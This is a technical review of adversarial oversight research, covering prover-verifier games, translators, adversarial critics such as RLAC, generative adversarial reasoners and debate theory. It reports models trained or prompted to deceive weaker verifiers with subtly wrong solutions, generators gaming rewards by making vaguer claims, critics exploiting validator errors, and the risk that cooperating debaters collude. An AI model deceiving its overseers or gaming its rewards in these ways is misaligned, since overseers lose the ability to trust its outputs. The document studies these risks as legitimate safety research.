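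An opponent that only follows a prompt is a weaker test. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them (6.1%). When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). Neither model had been trained on the game, and the paper warns that the rates do not cover provers that adapt. Haiku may also have already known some of the answers.

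### How well people judged the solutions

The main human study asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were valid. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The study collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four judges who did no better than chance. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than that model. Kirchner and colleagues show the judges' accuracy in charts without stating the percentages. The wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so the results don't show how well people resist deliberate deception.

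The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot with 10 judges, who had one minute per solution. They caught most of the flaws at first but fewer in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have made later flaws easier to catch, or fatigue could have made them harder. The pilot cannot separate these effects from the sneaky prover's improvement. GPT-4's ratings support the idea that the flaws became subtler. The worst part of a typical sneaky solution stayed clearly invalid, but the rest became more sound.

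Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that training powerful models to mislead weaker ones, as part of a method for building trust, could also make the powerful models better at manipulating people.

### What legibility costs in accuracy

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much over the starting model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. If both reports are right, the starting model scored about 40%. The loss of about 20 points is called the legibility tax.

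Part of the reason may be that the model has to use the same text to solve the problem and to show the verifier that its answer is right. A model often solves a problem better if it can try several approaches and correct itself, but the resulting text is harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues also noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers.

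The legibility tax may be smaller than the figures suggest. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have produced a less accurate but more legible model. That model would have made a fairer comparison, but Kirchner and colleagues had no principled way to choose when to stop.

Later evidence suggests that accuracy and legibility often conflict but don't have to. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) showed two weaker models parts of the reasoning of 12 openly available models and measured how often the weaker models could then reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among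 the four most accurate at 70%, ranked first. These models differ in much more than their training rewards, so the correlation does not show that training for correctness made the reasoning less useful.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another turn its rough work into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built this design. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and it is given the right answer so that it can avoid it.

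The faithful translator earns its reward for agreeing with the solver, even when the solver is wrong. This removes the pressure to solve the problem again while making the text clear. Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium in which the verifier commits first has these properties:

- The translator always gives the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts the translation whenever that answer is correct.
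- The verifier rejects every text with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The guarantee does not make the solver more accurate. If the solver is wrong, the translator repeats the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. The definition of "faithful" compares only final answers, so a faithful translation need not describe the solver's actual reasoning.

A more basic limitation of this proof and the one by Kirchner and colleagues is that both assume a verifier with perfect judgement is available. Since a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, such a verifier must recognise the right answer to every problem regardless of the accompanying text, so it would not need a clear solution. The proofs therefore have little bearing on the weak verifiers that the method is for.

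Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B, about a fifth as large, for the verifier. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, accuracy was:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is unsurprising because its prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it. This design almost guarantees that translation won't reduce accuracy, so the important question is whether the translations are easier to check.

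The evidence for that is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and better organised. But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. In one example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculated 42 and 126, then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translation contained almost the same steps and gave 126 as the answer. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right.

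The training reward may not encourage the translator to expose the solver's mistakes either. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average verifier score $s$ earns $-s$, while one with a below-average score earns −2. Kim and Lee compare four translations at a time and rescale the scores, so $s$ cannot exceed about 1.7. An above-average score therefore always earns a smaller penalty than a below-average one, even though a clear account of a wrong solution should lower the verifier's score.

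The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. Kim and Lee stopped that game at the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. They also changed several of Kirchner and colleagues' training settings. They acknowledge that letting the ordinary prover reason before writing its solution might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### One message or many questions

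In all these games, the prover writes one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this limits what the verifier can check, even in theory. Their comparison of protocols uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. The classes below are listed from smaller to larger, as far as mathematicians know:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems an ideal verifier can check |
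|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur training | Two opponents | One message | MA |
| Debate | Two opponents | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two with the same goal | Many rounds | NEXP |

NP contains yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. MA also lets the verifier make random choices and occasional errors. PSPACE includes problems that may have no short certificate, such as deciding who can force a win in certain board games played on boards of any size. A verifier can still test the prover's claim about such a game if it can ask the prover questions.

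A verifier can cross-examine two provers, as a detective might question two suspects in separate rooms. The provers can agree on a story beforehand but can't talk during the questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers. This is why two provers with the same goal can, in theory, support stronger checks than two opponents. These results assume provers with far more computing power than any real model, so they rank the protocols by potential but don't predict their accuracy.

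Hammond and Adam-Day also find that the original game's guarantee depends on narrow assumptions about the strategies available to the two modules. Without those assumptions, for some problems a valid protocol exists but reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. Their replacement judges the modules by their worst cases instead of their average, because averages can hide exploitable failures. A verifier that is always fooled on 1% of problems has the same average error as one that is fooled 1% of the time on every problem, but a prover can reliably exploit the first.

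The protocols were tested on judging whether Python programs met their specifications. Each task had one working program and another with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, over eight rounds of training. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Accuracy rose most, by about 11%, when the verifier questioned one or two provers. The two-prover version had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

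Some of this advantage came from a poorly trained baseline, the verifier trained alone. It started by rejecting most programs, and the training kept only the attempts in which the verifier was right. It therefore trained mostly on correct rejections and accepted even fewer programs, much like the verifiers in earlier cases that learned to reject everything. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, its accuracy rose sharply, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The same change reduced worst-case failures for every protocol, especially for debate.

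### When there is no answer key

Training all three modules in Kirchner and colleagues' game requires an answer key to determine which solutions should reward the helpful prover, which should reward the sneaky prover, and which the verifier should accept.

One of their experiments removed the key from the provers' rewards but kept it for the verifier. The prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. Its accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it found wrong solutions that scored well. Retraining the verifier on labelled examples of these solutions generally delayed the collapse in later rounds, and some verifiers prevented it for the full 8,000 steps. Using the key only for the verifier can therefore do much to keep the prover accurate, but the human test, which was part of the flawed pilot, found no clear improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

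For problems without an answer key, Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on subjects that have one and hoping that clear writing carries over. They also mention using agreement between solutions in place of a key. They tested neither idea, and relying on agreement can reinforce a common mistake, as happened when a model trained on its own majority votes.

In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), a verifier learns from a small labelled set and then judges solutions to unlabelled problems. The generator trains on solutions for which the verdict has low entropy, meaning that the verifier is confident. This filter removes doubtful labels when mistakes are accidental, but it would offer little protection in a game with a sneaky prover, whose reward is highest for wrong solutions that the verifier confidently accepts.

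*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) instead trains a verifier without labels. The verifier uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a statement, and its verdicts must obey logical rules. For example, it should not accept both "Shawna's father is 45" and "Shawna's father is not 45". But these rules alone cannot establish which statement is true. If the language model has misunderstood the problem, its activations may lead the verifier to verdicts that are consistent but wrong, and a prover built on the same model may make the same mistake.

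## A critic rewarded for finding the generator's errors

A generator that already makes plenty of unintentional mistakes can be trained without a sneaky prover, which writes deliberate errors so that a verifier can learn to find them. *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the generator write its best answer and rewards a second module, the critic, for naming a mistake in it. An external validator, such as a program that looks up facts in Wikipedia, tests whether the mistake is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

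These rewards always total 1, as they did in the electronics shop, where the verifier earned the most by rejecting everything. RLAC's critic can't maximize its reward that way, because it earns nothing for an accusation that the validator doesn't confirm. RL Tango's verifiers, which were trained jointly with a generator, also relied on an external check, but they gained nothing when the generator failed.

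### One false claim in a biography

In Wu and colleagues' first task, the generator writes short biographies. The critic's instructions include an example about Albert Einstein, in which the second of four sentences gives his birthplace as New York City. The correct response identifies sentence 2, states the false claim in at most eight words, and explains that Einstein was born in Ulm. The validator first checks that sentence 2 makes this claim, because otherwise the critic could earn rewards by inventing false claims and attributing them to the generator. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

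In each round, the generator writes ten biographies of every person in the training set, and the critic makes four accusations against each biography. A biography counts as bad if any accusation is confirmed and good otherwise. The generator learns from pairs of good and bad biographies through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The critic learns the same way from pairs of confirmed and rejected accusations.

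To state the objective, let $R(a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ meets requirement $c$, such as giving the right birthplace, and 0 if it doesn't. A fully correct answer meets every requirement, so its lowest value of $R$ is 1. Finding the lowest value would normally mean checking every requirement. Wu and colleagues give that search to the critic:

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb E\,[R(a,c)]$$

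The critic chooses $c$ after reading $a$, and $\mathbb E$ denotes the average. If the critic never misses an error, the generator that solves this game is also the one most likely to write fully correct answers. With a weaker critic, training still favours flawless answers, but by a smaller margin. For example, if the critic exposes 60% of flawed biographies, they score 0.4 on average, while flawless ones score 1.

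RLAC needs fewer validator calls because it checks only the suspicious claims. An eight-sentence biography makes about 30 claims, so checking them all takes about 30 calls. If only one claim is false, checking one at random would find it one time in 30. RLAC makes four calls however long the biography is. For a training set of 120 people, it makes 4,800 calls per round, compared with about 36,000 for checking every claim.

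### Quality and cost

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and ArmoRM, a reward model that gives the whole text one score without looking anything up. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies of 50 new people:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
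| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's biographies contained fewer wrong facts than FactTune-FS's, but also slightly fewer correct ones. The clearer benefit is that RLAC needed less than a fifth as many calls. In three repeated runs with a smaller model, the share of correct facts averaged 0.831 for RLAC and 0.793 for FactTune-FS. On medical topics the two were closer, at 0.955 and 0.945.

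The fact checker FactScore supplied both the verdicts in training and the scores in the test, so the test can't reveal errors that FactScore fails to detect. The number of calls also understates the compute RLAC uses, because RLAC has to train and run a second model.

The second task is programming. A program can receive endlessly many inputs, so nobody could list every requirement. The critic proposes an input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. In one example, a drawing program erased the picture whenever the user resized the canvas. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which could not reveal the fault, while the trained critic proposed enlarging a filled one.

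RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. AceCoder-Rule, which trains on a fixed set of tests, reached 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests and AceCoder-Rule about 7.86 million, but most of this 41-fold difference arose because RLAC trained on only 2,000 of the 22,000 problems. Per problem, AceCoder-Rule ran less than four times as many tests as RLAC, and such tests take little compute anyway.

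### What training the critic adds

To find out whether the critic has to learn, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained only the generator. In another version, they trained both modules but replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The results for eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B were:

| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
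| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic was slightly better on the main measure, but the generator trained against it had learned to state fewer facts. It gave nearly four fewer correct facts than the generator trained against a learning critic.

The frozen critic also became less useful. By the end of training, about 81% of the facts it flagged as errors were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. In the biographies from the frozen-critic run, about one fact in six was wrong. If both sets of figures come from the same model, flagging facts at random would have worked about as well as using the frozen critic.

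### A discriminator that judges slices of reasoning

RLAC needs a validator that can test the point the critic raises. Steps in a mathematical argument often have no such validator, because the answer key covers only the final answer. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to judge the steps. The method comes from generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to produce outputs that a discriminator can't distinguish from real examples.

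Their generator, called the reasoner, has 7 billion parameters, and the discriminator has 1.5 billion. A program divides the reasoning into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and the discriminator marks each one as sound or unsound. The reasoner earns 1 for a correct final answer, plus the share of its slices marked sound. The discriminator earns

$$\mathbb E_{\text{reference}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{\text{reasoner}}[\log(1-D(x))]+\tfrac12A$$

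Here $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to slice $x$ coming from a reference solution rather than from the reasoner, and $A$ measures how often its verdicts on slices agree with the correctness of the final answer. The first two terms reward the discriminator for telling the reasoner's slices from the reference ones, so it competes with the reasoner. The third term rewards it for approving the reasoner's slices when the final answer is right, which makes the design partly cooperative.

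The discriminator learns what makes a step sound from three indirect sources. Before joint training, it learns from slices labelled by another model, o4-mini. During joint training, it learns from the reference solutions and the answer key. None of these reliably shows whether a particular step is sound. Suppose a solution has nine sound slices and then an arithmetic slip that makes the answer wrong. A discriminator that judged every slice correctly would agree with the final result on only one slice in ten, while one that called every slice unsound would agree on all ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for matching the final result is noisy.

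Comparing the reasoner's work with reference solutions can also teach it their style instead of sound reasoning. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator to recognise the reasoning style of Google's Gemini, then trained a reasoner against it. Experts could tell the reasoner's slices from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% afterwards, although the reasoner had never trained on Gemini's text.

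The method still improved accuracy. The table gives percentages for two editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition, averaged over 30 runs:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter reasoner | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an ordinary frozen critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a frozen discriminator trained on labelled slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
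| With joint training, rewarding only agreement with the answer | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| With joint training, rewarding only the comparison with references | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| With joint training and both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The full method gains 7.3 points on AIME 2024. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of them, teaching the discriminator to judge slices for about as much, and training it alongside the reasoner for the other 2.7. A reasoner based on Llama improved from 43.7% to 53.7% with a discriminator of the same size. Training took 19 hours with the full method and 16 with the final-answer reward alone.

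Liu and colleagues also removed the final-answer reward and stopped each solution after three slices. The reasoner reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 in six hours. They suggest using this version for proofs, which have no final answer to check, but did not test it on any.

A small discriminator may not work everywhere. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a critic, smaller than its generator, that also learned to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning. It scored well by using shortcuts but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Labelled slices and the answer key may have kept Liu and colleagues' discriminator from doing the same.

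### False accusations

Before a critic has learned to find errors, it reports false ones. In RLAC's run with Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts initially fell from 0.653 to 0.641, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the critic reporting minor or nonexistent errors. The validator normally filters out the nonexistent ones. When its verdicts were random, it could not do so, and the generator ended up slightly worse than before training.

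Random verdicts are an extreme case, so that experiment shows that RLAC needs a validator but not how reliable it must be. Systematic errors can do more harm than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which accepting wrong answers made training collapse when the errors were systematic, but not when they were random.

An adversarial critic increases this danger because it learns to flag whatever the validator will confirm as an error. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and each biography contains 25 true claims. If the errors are independent, about 40% of biographies ($1-0.98^{25}$) contain at least one true claim that would earn the critic a reward. If these claims have something in common, such as a date missing from Wikipedia, the critic can learn to flag them, and the generator can learn to leave them out.

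Some tasks have no reliable validator. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLAC on judging sentiment, intentions, preferences and humour, without human labels for the rewards. RLAC raised scores on three benchmarks by 1.5 to 10.6 points and lowered the humour score by 1.2.

Their own method did better on all four, gaining 3.2 to 30.7 points. A frozen copy of the starting model writes tests that would favour one interpretation over another, for example whether a speaker's tone contradicts the words "Nice job". If the recording doesn't settle a test, the validator can abstain, and the test doesn't count. RLAC doesn't allow abstention, so an accusation that nobody can confirm counts in the generator's favour.

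### Answers that offer less to attack

RLAC's objective favours answers that make fewer claims. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time, a biography with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time, and one with 15 claims 46% of the time. The reward gives no credit for the extra correct claims. Requiring a set number of sentences helps, but a generator can still fill them with vague statements. This happened in the run with the frozen critic, where the generator stated fewer correct facts than before training.

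Rewards for accuracy can lead models to say too little even without an opponent. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding them for making as many claims as the original model restored the detail.

However, counting claims encourages padding. For every method that gave long answers, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of those answers. RLAC's count of correct facts doesn't exclude such claims, so it is incomplete evidence that the biographies became more informative.

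### A critic that keeps finding the same kind of error

A critic earns the same reward for any confirmed error, so it has no reason to vary the kind of error it reports as long as one kind keeps being confirmed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general tendency for training to narrow a model to a few outputs when several earn nearly equal rewards.

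If the generator learns to avoid one kind of error, a critic that is still learning has to find another, but a frozen critic can't adapt. In RLAC's programming task, the frozen critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones. The share that exposed real faults fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the programs was small. The final scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, were 93.3% and 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

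Another risk is that the generator may repeat old errors once the critic stops checking for them. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that the programs fail. To address the risk of repeated errors, it keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Half of the program writer's reward comes from these tests and half from new ones. But a test leaves the book once the current programs pass it, so the book can't detect an old fault that returns later.

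Wang and colleagues use separate models because a single model could write trivial tests for its own programs and make up for the poor testing score with a high programming score. RLAC would have the same problem if one model earned both rewards, because they would always total 1.

### Training that does not settle

An adversarial game can have a good solution that training never reaches. In a simple example, the generator controls a number $x$ and tries to increase the product $xy$, while the critic controls $y$ and tries to decrease it. At $x=y=0$, neither can gain by changing its own number. But if both repeatedly take small steps of size $\eta$ in the direction that helps them, the updates are

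$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x$$

Each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the two numbers circle the solution and slowly move away from it, even though each step is an improvement against the opponent's current position. A penalty that pulls both numbers towards zero can make them settle. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves convergence for a related game with such a penalty and a modified update rule, but leaves open whether training is stable for large language models.

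The clearest measurements come from financial data. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), a generator of trading data improved for 15 to 20 training steps in all three runs, then got worse as it began to exploit the critic. By step 50, one run was 25% worse than before training and the other two were back near their starting level. The critic's ability to distinguish real from generated data fell almost to chance and then recovered. Saving the generator's best version during training preserved the gains.

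Language models have shown milder forms of this. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) reports that, on a task based on research grants, the generator's success at fooling the judge repeatedly dropped and recovered. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the critic could only guess as the generator approached expert quality, which made its rewards noisy and training unstable. Letting the critic compare two answers and declare a tie reduced the problem. By contrast, *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found stable training and no obvious loss of variety over the rounds it examined.

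RLAC's accuracy also rose steadily after its initial dip. One likely reason is that a fixed validator must confirm the errors its critic claims to find, so the critic has to do more than tell the generator's work from an expert's. If the generator stops making errors, the validator rejects every claim, and neither module has a pair of better and worse outputs to learn from, so training stops rather than continuing on the critic's guesses. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which trains a programming critic using the results of running the code, likewise reports no exploitation of the reward and suggests the same explanation.

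## Debate between opponents compared with debate between partners

Debate is designed for questions that lack a validator like RLAC's. One module proposes an answer and defends it, another attacks it, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which side is right. The judge acts as the verifier, and may be a person or a model weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game that rewards the debater who wins. In other designs, the debaters are partners who try together to lead the judge to the right verdict.

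### Why opposition could help a weak judge

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday destination. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until a debater has no reply, rather than compare every merit of the two places. If the losing side had a better reply, it would have used it, so one short exchange is evidence about the arguments the debaters left out.

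Debate between opponents can reduce a large question to one that a limited judge can check. Suppose a debater claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are actually 172, and the judge can only add and test single numbers. The debater must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of the stated counts is wrong, and the opponent names it. The debater must then split that half in the same way. After ten splits, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one step to the debate, while counting the primes directly would take about twice as long. This narrowing is why debate can, in theory, settle any problem in PSPACE.

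The argument assumes that both debaters play well. If the opponent can't tell which half contains the false count, the lie goes unrefuted. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting. They hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would find good strategies as it had in Go. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater in the original scheme might have to simulate a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many.

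Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using a judge that was a classifier shown only a few pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't falsify the pixels they revealed, and the same restriction made Morgana's game winnable for Arthur.

### Learning what convinces the judge

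Irving and colleagues' theory describes debaters who already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether debaters can learn this from the verdicts. In each round, the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and gives an argument, the Responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict. A debate can include several exchanges of argument and reply, but the examples below need only one.

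The debaters know a set of standards the judge might be using, but not which one it is. Under every standard in the set, the Proposer can defend the right answer to any question against all replies, but the Responder can always defeat a wrong answer. Let $y_t$ be the right answer in round $t$, $\hat y_t$ the Proposer's answer and $\tilde y_t$ the verdict. Over $T$ rounds, the number of mistakes $M$ and the two debaters' losses are

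$$M=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t\neq y_t],\qquad L_P=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_t\neq\hat y_t],\qquad L_R=T-L_P$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A mistake is therefore a wrong answer from the Proposer, even if the judge accepts it. Opponents each try to reduce their own loss, while partners both try to reduce $M$. Nobody tells the debaters $y_t$, so they can't count their mistakes directly.

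### The reply that an opponent can withhold

Suppose the electronics shop is asked in every round whether a customer can return a laptop she has opened. The right answer is "no". The Proposer can cite clause A or clause B of the returns policy. Clause A is decisive: if the Proposer cites it, the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer cites clause B, the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder supports. The debaters don't know the right answer or which clause is decisive.

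The Proposer picks one of the four combinations of answer and clause at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and tries another when it loses. The verdicts depend on whether the Responder agrees with the Proposer's answer or contradicts it:

| Proposer's answer and clause | Verdict if the Responder agrees | Verdict if the Responder contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| "No", clause A | "No", Proposer wins | "No", Proposer wins |
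| "No", clause B | "No", Proposer wins | "Yes", Proposer loses |
| "Yes", clause A | "No", Proposer loses | "No", Proposer loses |
| "Yes", clause B | "Yes", Proposer wins | "No", Proposer loses |

If the Proposer starts with "yes" and clause B and the Responder agrees, the Proposer wins and never changes its answer, so every round is a mistake. Only the reply "no" would have defeated the wrong answer. The Proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so the average number of mistakes is at least $T/4$. If the Responder always contradicts the Proposer, the Proposer loses an average of only 1.5 debates before it finds the winning combination.

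An opponent can agree because Lechner and colleagues first define a good strategy by the debater's loss in the worst case. For the Responder, the worst case is a Proposer that gives an unbeatable argument every time. The Responder then loses all $T$ rounds whatever it says, so every strategy, including agreeing, counts as equally good. An opponent trained to win as often as possible on average would have a reason to contradict.

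The repaired definition replaces the Responder's loss with its regret, which leaves out the rounds that no reply could have won. Agreeing with a beatable answer then counts against the Responder. The total number of mistakes can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because the Responder could have won every round in which the Proposer was mistaken. Each of those rounds adds to the Proposer's regret if the Responder won it, and to the Responder's regret if it didn't.

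Partners can solve this example with at most one mistake. The Responder replies "no" in two debates, while the Proposer cites clause A in one and clause B in the other. If the right answer were "yes", the debate citing the decisive clause would end in a "yes" verdict, so two "no" verdicts establish that the answer is "no". If the Proposer answers "yes" in one debate and "no" in the other, only one of those answers can be wrong.

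### Opponents who need not learn

A second example compares partners with opponents evaluated by regret. It has one easy question, for which the judge announces the right answer whatever the debaters say, and an unlimited number of new questions to which the right answer is always "no". For each new question, the Proposer must choose between two arguments, one that always wins and one that lets the Responder win. The Proposer can't tell from earlier questions which is which.

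If only new questions come up, the Proposer loses at least half of its debates on average, so its worst-case regret is at least $T/2$. But a Proposer that tosses a coin whenever it gets the easy question also loses only half of its debates, so it is optimal by this measure. If the easy question comes up 100 times, this Proposer makes 50 mistakes on average. Partners make at most one, because they remember the first verdict.

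In this example, the Responder withholds nothing, since it contradicts the Proposer whenever that can win, and the judge reveals the right answer in the first debate. The Proposer could remember that answer and still be optimal by the same measure. The opponents never learn only because their objective allows the Proposer to ignore the answer, not because competition forces it to.

### How wrong verdicts multiply mistakes

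Lechner and colleagues write $d$ for the lowest maximum number of mistakes that partners can guarantee with a faultless judge. To achieve it, the partners keep track of every standard that fits the verdicts so far, and choose the answer and arguments that minimise the total number of mistakes they could make. This total includes earlier rounds as well as later ones, because the partners may not yet know which of their earlier answers were wrong.

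A judge that is occasionally wrong can make this much harder. Suppose that if the right answer is "yes", exactly one of 20 arguments will convince the judge, and if it is "no", none will. Each debate can test two arguments, one from each debater, so ten debates can test them all. If the Proposer alternates between "yes" and "no" during those debates, the partners make at most five mistakes.

If the judge may overlook the convincing argument up to three times, the partners can't rule out an argument until they have tried it four times. They may then need 40 debates and make 20 mistakes, 15 of them due to the three wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there are cases in which $k$ wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. They also prove that partners can always keep the average number of mistakes at or below $16kd$.

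In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, $k$ wrong labels add about $k$ mistakes plus a smaller term. A wrong verdict in a debate can do more harm because it may hide the only useful argument, and the partners then have to search again.

Another of their examples shows how wrong verdicts can remove all the useful information. A faultless judge gives the right answer for three of the four possible combinations of arguments. Partners who choose arguments at random therefore get the right verdict 75% of the time, and if they follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a third of the verdicts are forced to be wrong, the share of right ones falls to ⅔ × ¾ = ½, which is no better than coin tosses. Over 300 debates, about 100 faulty verdicts lead to an average of 150 mistakes.

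These lower bounds apply to both opponents and partners, so they are a reason to distrust unreliable judges but not to prefer cooperation. The theorems prove that such cases exist, without showing that they are typical. Lechner and colleagues built the examples so that the objectives would lead to different results, and their debaters choose strategies for the worst case instead of training neural networks by gradient descent.

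The partners' objective of making as few mistakes as possible is also an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in training. A training program can't reward them for avoiding mistakes without knowing the right answers, and rewarding both for the judge's approval instead would encourage them to collude.

### An opponent in training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an opponent can help during training. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, a generator earned reward when the judge approved its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the generator,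 the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy, not to set these rewards.

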